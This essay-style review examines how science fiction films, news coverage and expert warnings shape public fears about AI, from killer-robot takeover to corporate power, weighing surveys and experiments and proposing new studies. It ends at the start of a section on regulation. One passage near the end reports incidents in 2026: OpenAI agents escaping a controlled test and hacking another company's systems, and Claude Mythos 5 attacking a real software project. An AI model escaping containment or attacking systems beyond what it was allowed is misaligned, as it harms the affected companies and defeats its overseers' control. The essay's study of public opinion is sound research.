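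The kind of film may explain part of the disagreement. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that people who had watched frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons than people who had watched *Star Trek*. The films may have caused this difference, but people who already dislike weapons may prefer *Star Trek* or avoid both.

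Nader and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 where they got their information about AI and what they thought it could do. Of these, 560 named entertainment, 572 named the news, and many named both. Only 228 people, or 19 percent, thought AI could take over the world, and those who learned about AI from entertainment were not significantly more likely to think so. They were more likely to believe AI could replace workers or spy on people, worries closer to Marta's than to Joe's, but so were those who relied on the news.

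Dreksler and colleagues also cite this survey for a link between finding fictional AI realistic and believing in an apocalyptic robot, but the evidence for that link is poor. Of the 455 people who found AI in entertainment realistic, 108 (24 percent) thought that AI could take over the world, compared with 33 of the 175 (19 percent) who found it unrealistic. The article gives a p-value of .005, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large in only about one in 200 surveys. A standard chi-square test on the same counts gives about .19, or roughly one in five. The abstract also misprints the significance threshold for the general link between beliefs about fictional and real AI as p < 0.5, which almost any result could meet, whereas the method section uses 0.05.

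People who found fictional AI realistic were also more hopeful. Leaving out those who were neither optimistic nor pessimistic about AI's future, 83 percent of people who found the fiction realistic were optimistic, compared with 64 percent of those who found it unrealistic. The people who found it realistic may have been thinking of friendly machines. When Nader and colleagues asked which images of AI came to mind, 647 people chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots.

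Fiction's varied pictures of AI fit poorly with cultivation theory, which works best when the media keep repeating one message. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* sorts 115 fictional AIs into four types, which Pintér lists as human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers and infrastructure. A child who grows up with R2-D2 and the Terminator learns that robots can be loyal friends or murderers. People may still remember the frightening stories longer.

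### Questioning the same people twice

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to separating cause from effect. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Both times they measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it.

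The researchers began by asking people what first came to mind about artificial intelligence. About 13 percent described it as a danger that could get out of hand, and 9 percent as a source of progress. The researchers call the first view a Pandora's box frame. About 11 percent mentioned science fiction, including 35 people who named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Only 56 people, or 3 percent, mentioned a takeover or the end of the world.

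Regular viewers of science fiction were more likely to mention fictional AI. Each step up the four-step viewing scale, which ran from less than a few times a month to nearly every day, multiplied the odds by e^0.28, or about 1.3. (The article prints 10.02, evidently another misprint.) But regular viewers were no more likely than others to describe AI as a danger. People who mentioned a fictional AI also supported the technology no less than people who didn't, after adjusting for their other views and habits.

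The amount of science fiction people watched in March did not predict any overall change in their support for AI by the autumn. The estimated effect was 0.02 points per step on the viewing scale, with a standard error of 0.03. The lightest and heaviest viewers were three steps apart, so the 95% range for the difference between them runs from about 0.1 points less support to 0.2 points more. This makes it unlikely that watching science fiction greatly reduced support over those six months. However, Brewer and colleagues measured support for AI, and people can support a technology they fear. Most viewers had also seen their first robot films long before 2020, so any effect of those films would already have been present in March.

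The link between watching science fiction and later support seemed to depend on viewers' other habits. Among people who followed technology news almost daily, predicted later support was 2.89 for frequent science fiction viewers and 2.30 for those who rarely watched it. Among people who seldom followed such news, viewing made almost no difference. By contrast, frequent viewers who regularly talked about technology had a lower predicted score (1.77) than frequent viewers who rarely did (2.65).

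Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly favourable news made the menacing films seem exaggerated, while conversations focused on those films because they are more dramatic. In their sample of 114 news stories from that period, 55 percent presented AI as progress and 33 percent as a danger. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention both ideas, and on balance they became more supportive of AI, with a difference of about 0.3 points between the lightest and heaviest users of that news. The explanation fits the idea that people use films selectively, but nobody recorded the conversations. Films, news and conversation together also explained less than one additional percent of the differences in people's later support.

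### Experiments with films

Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films. Twenty-nine watched *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), a comedy about a man who says he is building a time machine. Immediately after the film and again about 16 days later, the researchers asked the students about robots that care for the elderly.

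Students who had seen the robot film said they had a clearer idea of what such robots do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were not reliably more willing to use one. Their willingness was 0.16 points higher, with a plausible range from about 0.3 points lower to 0.65 points higher.

The robot film didn't work better on students who were more absorbed in it, but the experiment was too small to rule out such a difference. With about 28 people per group, researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.75 standard deviations, which is large for the effect of one film. The students were also judging a kindly robot, and nobody measured fear. Appel and colleagues expect that a film in which technology punishes human arrogance might make viewers more negative.

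Some related experiments suggest that stories can make machines seem less strange. Two of the same researchers, Martina Mara and Markus Appel, had people read either a short story or a factual leaflet about a robot, and those who read the story found the robot less eerie. Viewers may also discount what they see in science fiction more than what they see in a hospital drama. In an experiment by Rapp and colleagues, people used information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but did so less often when the story had a fantastical setting.

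There is less evidence on menacing stories. James Bingaman, Brewer and others showed Americans pictures and texts that described AI as either progress or a danger. Support for AI was lowest among people who read that it was a danger and saw menacing images such as Skynet. Film images can therefore add to the effect of a worrying text, but the experiment did not test the effect of a story. Young and Carpenter tried to remind people of science fiction before asking them about autonomous weapons, but this made no significant difference on its own.

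In a more recent study, Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini had 128 engineering students watch films and read an article about people and robots. Nearly half then thought a technological takeover was realistic, but the study did not directly test whether the films caused this view. As Pintér points out, there is no way to know what the students thought beforehand. There was also no comparison group that watched something else, so the films may have changed nothing.

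### How students in Budapest used films

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) asked what fiction enables people to imagine. (Robert Pinter also wrote the Hungarian review.) They interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 in Budapest, none of whom studied science or engineering or worked in IT. They interviewed half between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025. Each student was asked to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely, and was asked separately what they really expected to happen.

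The students easily imagined bad futures. One described people fleeing from flames in a civil war against robots, then added that this probably came from a film whose title he didn't know. Another feared a life in which machines did everything and people sat at home "like in WALL-E". Asked about a distant bad future, one student answered only, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used a title or familiar reference as shorthand in this way and expected the interviewer to understand.

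The students' descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague. One student said that "healthcare and education would be much better" and expected every country to be safer. Many described a life much like today's, but with robots that cooked and cleaned or homes that obeyed spoken commands. A few mentioned hopeful fiction, such as *Star Wars*, and some described a good future in detail. More than half of the students said that the bad future was easier to talk about.

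Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories. They worry that people who cannot picture a good future with AI will find it hard to work towards one and can only react to dangers. They suggest workshops in which people agree on a desirable future and then work out the steps to reach it.

The cause of the gap is less certain than its existence among these students. One of them said that a happy world offers less drama, which may be true of any subject. If Vicsek and Pinter had also asked about the future of medicine or cities, they could have checked whether people always describe disaster more vividly than contentment. Asking about a time 50 to 100 years away also encourages answers drawn from science fiction, because nobody has experienced it.

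The students seldom treated films as forecasts. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most of the rest believed it exaggerates real problems. They tended to put the worst scenarios 100 to 200 years away and considered them unlikely even then. A few had reacted against the films' gloom and become more positive about AI.

Students did not have to like science fiction to use its images. Fifty of the 60 mentioned it without prompting, but only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, yet seven of those eight brought it up unprompted. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

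People can learn about the Terminator from jokes, friends and the news without watching the films. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". Surveys that count how often people watch science fiction don't measure this exposure. If nearly everyone has absorbed the image of a killer robot, comparing viewers with non-viewers will underestimate its influence.

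### What changed when people could use chatbots

The students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed after ChatGPT appeared relied less on films. In 2021 and 2022, many students had encountered nothing more advanced than Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which several did not consider real AI. By 2024, many had used chatbots or image generators, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought that using AI showed that films exaggerated, but others wondered what would come next if a machine could already converse so fluently.

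The researchers interviewed different students in each period, so they could not observe anyone changing their mind. News coverage of AI also grew between the two sets of interviews, and it may have contributed as much as personal experience did.

One experiment suggests that using a chatbot may not quickly replace older ideas about AI. In April 2023, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues randomly assigned some of 220 people to have a short conversation with a chatbot (*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*). The conversation changed some of their feelings, but not their feelings about AI as a whole. Pauketat and colleagues' distinction between general and specific mental models may explain why. Years of daily use may have more effect than one short conversation.

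### Which explanation fits best

The evidence best supports the view that people take images from fiction and use them for their own purposes. The Hungarian students drew on films they disliked or had never seen, and did not expect the events in them to happen. Brewer's science fiction viewers had fictional machines in mind but supported AI about as much as anyone else. How people interpreted the films also seemed to depend on the news they followed and the conversations they had.

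Films may still shape people's opinions as well as illustrate the ones they already hold. *Robot & Frank* gave viewers a clearer idea of a care robot, and *The Terminator* could just as well give them a clearer idea of a takeover. One Hungarian student thought first of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, then decided on reflection that the future would not be like that. We cannot tell from Vicsek and Pinter's interviews whether students like this one adjust too little from what they saw in films, as Eliezer Yudkowsky feared.

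Old films are also a poor explanation for recent changes in opinion. Since 2023, fear that AI will end humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives, although both groups had known the Terminator for decades. These films could still have made new warnings easier to picture.

The similarity between plots and fears does not show which came first. *Great Expectations?* reports that people worry about autonomous robots, replacement by machines and loss of control, and notes that these fears match typical science fiction. Screenwriters may have taught audiences those fears, or built their plots around fears audiences already had. Pintér traces the stories to much older myths, such as the myth of Pandora, who released the world's evils by opening a forbidden container.

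Researchers have barely tested whether fearful people choose frightening films. The Hungarian interviews count against a simple version of this idea, since many students who did not say they liked science fiction used its images. Differences in who chooses to watch could also hide an effect of the films. If people who love technology watch the most science fiction, their enthusiasm could cancel out any fear the films cause, and a survey would find no difference between viewers and non-viewers. Brewer and colleagues adjusted for people's earlier support for AI, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

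### An experiment that could decide the matter

Pintér's review of English-language research published up to 2025 concludes that experiments are scarce and long-term studies are missing. Researchers continue to publish surveys, such as Negi, Negi and colleagues' survey of 151 Indian students in *Shaping Machines in Our Image*, but a single survey cannot establish whether people watched the films before or after they became afraid.

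A decisive experiment would first measure participants' fears a few weeks before they watched a film, with separate questions about AI systems and the people who own them. Researchers would then describe four films and ask each participant which one they would prefer to watch. One film would be about an AI takeover, one about greedy AI owners (as in *Mountainhead*, 2025), and one about a friendly machine. The fourth would be an equally tense thriller without AI, to check whether any frightening film makes people nervous. Researchers would record the choices but assign the films at random.

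The participants' choices would show whether fearful people prefer takeover films, and the random assignment would show how those films affect viewers, including people who would normally avoid them. Participants would describe AI in their own words and answer the original questions again on the day they watched, two weeks later and after six months.

| | Films create fear | People borrow images from films | Fearful people choose frightening films |
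|---|---|---|---|
| Before the film | Fear has little to do with which film people prefer | Fear has little to do with which film people prefer | The most fearful tend to prefer the takeover film |
| After the takeover film | Fear of AI rises and stays higher | More people mention the film, but fear hardly changes | Fear hardly changes |

More than one explanation could be right. Fearful people might prefer the takeover film, and it might also frighten people who would have avoided it. The film about owners would test whether fiction can strengthen Marta's suspicions as well as Joe's, a question the studies of robot films did not examine.

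The groups would have to be much larger than Appel's. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, researchers need about 2 × (2.8 / 0.25)² ≈ 250 people per film, or 1,000 in all. They could also add a group that reads articles about severe, large-scale risks. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment on how articles describe AI, included such a group to check whether one reading session could measurably change opinions. If the articles changed people's answers and the takeover film did not, insensitive questions would be a less likely explanation for the film's lack of effect.

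Questionnaire ratings may not predict what people do. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose experiments that simulate future technologies and record behaviour as well as attitudes, though they acknowledge serious doubts about whether the results apply to real life. Such an experiment could have participants work with an AI agent after the film and decide how much it may do without their approval. A viewer who says the film was nonsense might still monitor the agent more closely.

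Even this experiment would not test the effect of a lifetime of films. That would require asking the same people every year about both their viewing and their fears, preferably starting in childhood. Researchers could then compare how well viewing predicts later fear with how well fear predicts later viewing. Brewer and colleagues asked about viewing only once, in March 2020, so they could check whether viewing predicted later fear but not the reverse.

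## What news coverage and expert warnings do to opinion

Researchers and executives say in the news that AI could end humanity, so people don't need films to encounter the idea. In September 2026, 69 percent of Americans had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, according to a poll in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

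News may influence opinion through what communication scholars call "agenda-setting", in which people think an issue is more important the more coverage it receives. If Joe read about rogue AI systems every morning, he might come to see them as the main problem with AI, even if half the articles were sceptical. If other readers did too, they might take less interest in problems like those at Marta's call centre.

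### What news about AI covers

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the largest count of what journalists write about AI's dangers. It covers 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to find the 16,312 articles that mentioned a negative effect of AI and to sort those effects into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

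| Type of risk | Share of articles that mention a negative effect | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Relying too much on AI, loss of creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual images, instructions for making weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control that leads to war |
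| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

Existential risk thus appeared in about 1,180 articles, or 3 percent of those collected. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a writer who had covered the backlash against social media calls the panic over AI "so much more extreme". Alarming articles were a small part of the coverage in those years, but a few may leave a strong impression.

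The table does not show how often journalists wrote about Marta's fear, because GPT-4o recognised the category for power so poorly that Allaham and colleagues left it out of their results. About a quarter of the articles mentioned economic risks such as lost jobs, but an article about lost jobs need not blame the owners. All the figures are approximate, since GPT-4o put about 15 percent of effects into a plainly wrong category when tested on 1,060 that people had already sorted.

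Some news coverage of AI seems to accuse somebody of greed. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) had two language models state the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations. "Exploitation" and "greed" were more typical of North American articles than of those from China, India and the Middle East, where "progress", "prosperity" and "cooperation" were more common. The first two words could describe a company, but the keywords don't show whom the journalists had in mind.

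North American articles were also about 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral. Much of this difference may come from a general habit of reporting bad news. Piper and Pearman estimate that 33 percent of North American articles about AI were negative in tone, compared with 41 percent of North American articles on other subjects. In the other regions, the figures were 13 to 15 percent for AI and 15 to 25 percent for other subjects. When they compared articles of similar tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5 points. But that comparison may understate the gap, because an article about a real danger from AI will be negative for that reason.

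This coverage may not explain why North Americans in the polls were more nervous about AI than people in China. Few people in China get their news from English-language outlets, and editors everywhere may choose stories that match what their readers already think.

American outlets also differ by political leaning. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same team, covers six countries, with more detail on the United States. When right-leaning outlets wrote about unsafe AI, they focused on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about systems that fail or are easy to trick.

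Deliberate misuse of AI appeared in 43 percent of the articles on AI's harms in the right-leaning outlets and 36 percent of those in the left-leaning outlets. Some right-leaning outlets accused the government of using AI to promote left-wing ideas, and some left-leaning outlets feared that AI would spread far-right propaganda. Both stories resemble the elite-control view, but with political opponents controlling the tool.

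These patterns count against the simple theory that coverage of extinction creates fear of it. Across the 27 countries, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of articles, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning outlets. Yet in the United States, YouGov has found that fear that AI will end humanity has grown since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives. This comparison is limited because coverage may have changed since October 2024 and people do not read only outlets that share their politics. Still, readers' trust in the people giving the warnings may matter more than how often they see the warnings.

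### Whom journalists quote

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67 percent of the people quoted in the *New York Times*'s AI coverage from January to March 2024 worked for commercial technology companies. Only 3.5 percent of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations, such as charities and campaign groups. The newspaper called company employees "AI experts" but described a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, as an "outside expert".

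This reliance on industry sources predates ChatGPT. In a 2018 British study described in Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a third of the sources came from industry, and nearly 60 percent of articles centred on companies' products, initiatives or announcements. The two studies can't show whether the industry's share has grown, because the British one covers several outlets and the other covers a single American newspaper.

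A few executives receive most of the media coverage of AI leaders. The media-monitoring company Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. Sam Altman received 33 percent of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27 percent and Dario Amodei 4 percent. People who hold the elite-control view could take this as a sign that these executives have power over public debate as well as the technology.

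Company sources do not necessarily make the news more frightening. *Disappointment or hype* (2026), a study of three leading American daily newspapers, found that coverage was mostly cautious and focused on current uses of AI. The tone was more positive when only developers or sellers discussed their own products. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study, found 11 articles that centred on long-term risks such as extinction. Academics accounted for eight of them, people from industry for one, and people with ties to both for two. These small studies fit poorly with the suspicion that companies use journalists mainly to spread fear of a takeover, though a few remarks by a famous executive could have more influence than many articles by professors.

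### Coverage after the warnings of 2023 and 2026

The open letter calling for a six-month pause appeared in March 2023, and the statement on extinction risk followed in May. CNN (2023) complained that news organisations had treated the statement "as just another headline".

The Swedish study found a similar pattern. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, mainly because of articles about short-term risks, such as racial bias in police facial recognition. Articles about long-term risks increased only modestly, and most articles did not make an argument about risk.

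*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that journalists used many more words of warning after the chatbot's release, and more often referred to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what the danger was. Marta and Joe could both read such a phrase and think the journalist agreed with them.

Neither study can separate the effect of the open letters from that of ChatGPT's release a few months earlier. Journalists might have written more about AI's dangers in 2023 even without the letters.

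The warnings of September 2026 were more personal. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. CBS, the BBC, the *Guardian* and Axios covered his remark. Researchers do not yet seem to have published a comparable count of articles from 2026, so takeover may now account for much more than 7 percent of the coverage of AI's dangers.

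### The distraction hypothesis

Many critics of such warnings believe that talk of extinction draws concern away from the harms AI is already doing. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis. The best argument for it begins with limited attention. A legislature can debate only a few AI bills a year, and most readers will finish only a few articles about AI. Extinction sounds worse than any other harm, so people who take it seriously may put it first. Because the danger lies in future systems, companies can also discuss it without changing anything they sell today.

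The scientific journal *Nature* took this position in a June 2023 editorial, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff make a version of this argument that is closer to Marta's concerns. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), they argue that the story of an imminent takeover distracts the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power. If they are right, Joe's fear hurts Marta's cause even when he sympathises with her.

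The argument that extinction talk distracts people from present harms by increasing hype and investment needs evidence at each step. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development then made people worry about extinction. Even if extinction talk did bring in money, more investment would not necessarily make anyone care less about present harms.

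One worry about AI might also strengthen another, as *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues. Someone who reads that engineers cannot fully control their most advanced systems may become less willing to let an AI system assess an insurance claim.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, balanced the samples by gender and political ideology, and registered their predictions before seeing the results.

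The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

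Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, the researchers asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it, a measure they call "capability". They later realised that this question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how serious it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

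The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read nothing. A positive number means the headlines raised the rating. The p-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses, since a few of the 69 would probably have appeared statistically significant by chance.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below .01 |
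| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | .01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | .25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below .01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | .22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | .56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | .37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | .71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | .051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | .67 |

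The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The headlines do not appear to have distracted people from immediate harms. Six of the seven ratings of those harms rose, although only the rise in the first experiment was statistically reliable.

The exception is a 0.42-point fall in how serious people thought the impact of immediate harms would be. It narrowly missed the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance and is the study's best evidence for distraction. The third experiment did not reproduce it. Judging from the published effect and its unadjusted p-value, the plausible range in that experiment runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely.

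The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. In May, half the participants were British and each person rated only one statement per category, whereas in June everyone rated all the statements. Either change might explain the difference. The data are public, so other researchers could check whether the fall occurred mainly in Britain.

Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and more capable of doing so. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally. Bias, misinformation and job losses remained among their main concerns even after they read about extinction.

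Hoes and Gilardi therefore provide good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people stop caring about present harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more cautious than the title, saying only that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

Separate ratings are a weak test of the hypothesis, because people can rate both dangers highly. Limited attention matters when people have to choose, for example between two petitions or two candidates. The researchers also asked participants to rank risks in the first two experiments, but the published article focuses on the ratings.

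The warnings of 2023 may already have distracted people in all four groups, including the one that read nothing, before the experiment began. If so, five more headlines might have made little difference. The article also does not list concentrated corporate power among the immediate harms, so the results provide little evidence about the version of the hypothesis that would matter most to Marta.

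### Lawmakers, funders and newsrooms

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on giving AI human traits, points out that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open the possibility that governments could neglect present harms even while voters remain concerned about them. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

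*Big bang, low bar* mentions discussions of the risk of human extinction from AI in the White House and 10 Downing Street in 2023. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects such as misuse and loss of control, and only one dealt with threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The government explained that other international bodies were already working on those threats.

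The summit is the clearest case in which extreme risks took up time that politicians could have spent on present harms. The main American policy of that year, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, suggests the opposite, since it covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Members of Congress from both parties also introduced bills that year on workers' rights, faked images and interference in elections, though bills are easy to introduce and few become law.

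Funders kept supporting organisations that work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current effects. But nobody knows how much these foundations would have given if the public had never heard of extinction risk. Some may have given more because the warnings made AI a prominent subject.

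News articles about extinction seem to have taken little space from other subjects, at least until late 2024. They were rare compared with articles about jobs or privacy, and the Swedish study found that the number of articles on short-term risks rose at the same time.

Distraction may be more of a problem in academic research. The papers on existential risk that Bareis and colleagues reviewed almost never discussed the power of large technology companies. But this is evidence of distraction only if the researchers would otherwise have studied corporate power, and many might have worked on something else.

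### A talk about extinction at Harvard

A long discussion could have more influence than five headlines. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to about 180 people at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and afterwards. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

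Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies continued largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who could be matched across both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent.

That jump exaggerates the change. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent and 60–80 percent, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. The median could therefore only stay at 50 percent or jump to another midpoint, and a few people crossing the 60 percent line might have been enough to move it. The average rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

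People who knew little about the subject changed their minds most.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this if the arguments were persuasive but much of the audience already knew them. We would also expect it if newcomers were less able to spot weaknesses in the arguments. The self-described experts moved the other way, but only two of the ten changed their answer. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just heard an unexpected argument might have been more willing to admit they had known little.

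The audience had chosen to attend a lecture on a book with an alarming title. Before the lecture, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70 percent agreed with the same statement, as did about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who attend a talk by Soares may be more open to his arguments than people who don't, so the same talk might persuade a smaller share of a random audience.

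The second survey came straight after the event, when the arguments were fresh and people had not had time to look for counterarguments. Some people may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who answered both. No comparison group heard a different talk, and one of the two researchers gave the talk they were studying.

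The event still shows that an hour of argument can make some interested newcomers more worried about AI takeover. It does not test the distraction hypothesis, because the survey had no questions about jobs, bias or the power of companies.

### How long the effect of a warning lasts

Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Kestin and Soares questioned their participants again weeks later, so the effects they measured may have disappeared within days or grown as people noticed more news on the subject. Their results also can't show how people respond to hearing the same warning repeatedly, which might make the danger seem more real or might make people get used to it.

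In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell between 2023, the year of the open letters, and 2025. This suggests that if the letters made people more negative about AI in general, the effect did not last. Gallup has no figure from before 2023, so its surveys can't show whether the letters had that effect at all.

Belief in the danger itself seems to have persisted through the quieter period. In October 2025, 11 months before Coxon resigned, a YouGov poll for Yahoo News asked 1,770 Americans how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles, 53 percent said somewhat or very likely, and 63 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that humans would lose control of AI. These answers may mix long-held beliefs with opinions that respondents formed only when asked.

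Even a lasting belief may have little influence on what people do. In the same survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths.

Researchers could study repeated exposure by sending one randomly chosen group a weekly warning about AI for several months, sending another group ordinary technology news, and questioning both again half a year after the last message. The content of the ordinary news would matter because it could also change opinions. In 2020, when technology news was mostly favourable to AI, Brewer and colleagues found that people who followed it became slightly more supportive of the technology.

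### Warnings, incidents and experience with AI in 2026

Americans became more negative about AI between 2025 and 2026, but the September warnings cannot explain most of the change. Negative views had already risen in Quinnipiac's polls by March 2026, six months before Coxon's resignation, and the September poll found no further increase.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll is better timed for measuring their effect, since it finished on 20 September and repeated a question from August. The share of Americans who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 to 39 percent. If the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277 people, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 4 points, so opinion may not have changed.

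However, both polls asked about AI's overall effect, and warnings of extinction may barely influence answers to that question. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines changed beliefs about extinction more clearly than beliefs about anything else. Politico's September poll asked about the destruction of humanity, and about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate chance of it. This is hard to compare with YouGov's 53 percent a year earlier, because a "moderate chance" is not the same as "somewhat likely". To measure the effect of the warnings, pollsters would have had to ask the same people the same question about extinction shortly before and after 8 September.

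Incidents involving AI systems may have worried people more than predictions did. OpenAI said that its agents had escaped from a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems, and Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project in July. The warnings came so soon after these incidents that a September poll cannot separate their effects. The incidents may also have made the warnings more believable, so that neither would have had the same effect alone. But the incidents, like the warnings, came after March, so they cannot explain the earlier rise.

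More people were also using AI, but the polls give little reason to think that using it made them more negative. Annenberg found that heavy users were less worried than non-users. Someone could still find a chatbot useful and become more worried about AI after seeing what it can do.

People can also experience AI without choosing to use it. Marta may never have touched the system that replaced her, and an applicant may suspect that software rejected a CV before anyone read it. Such experiences would help explain why young adults, many of whom are looking for their first job, became more negative about AI faster than other Americans. They would also fit the timing, because employers were already using AI before the warnings and incidents of 2026. Researchers could test this by following workers whose employers introduce AI and similar workers whose employers do not, and asking both groups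 whether they are more afraid of the system or of the people who bought it.

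## Which story wins support for regulation

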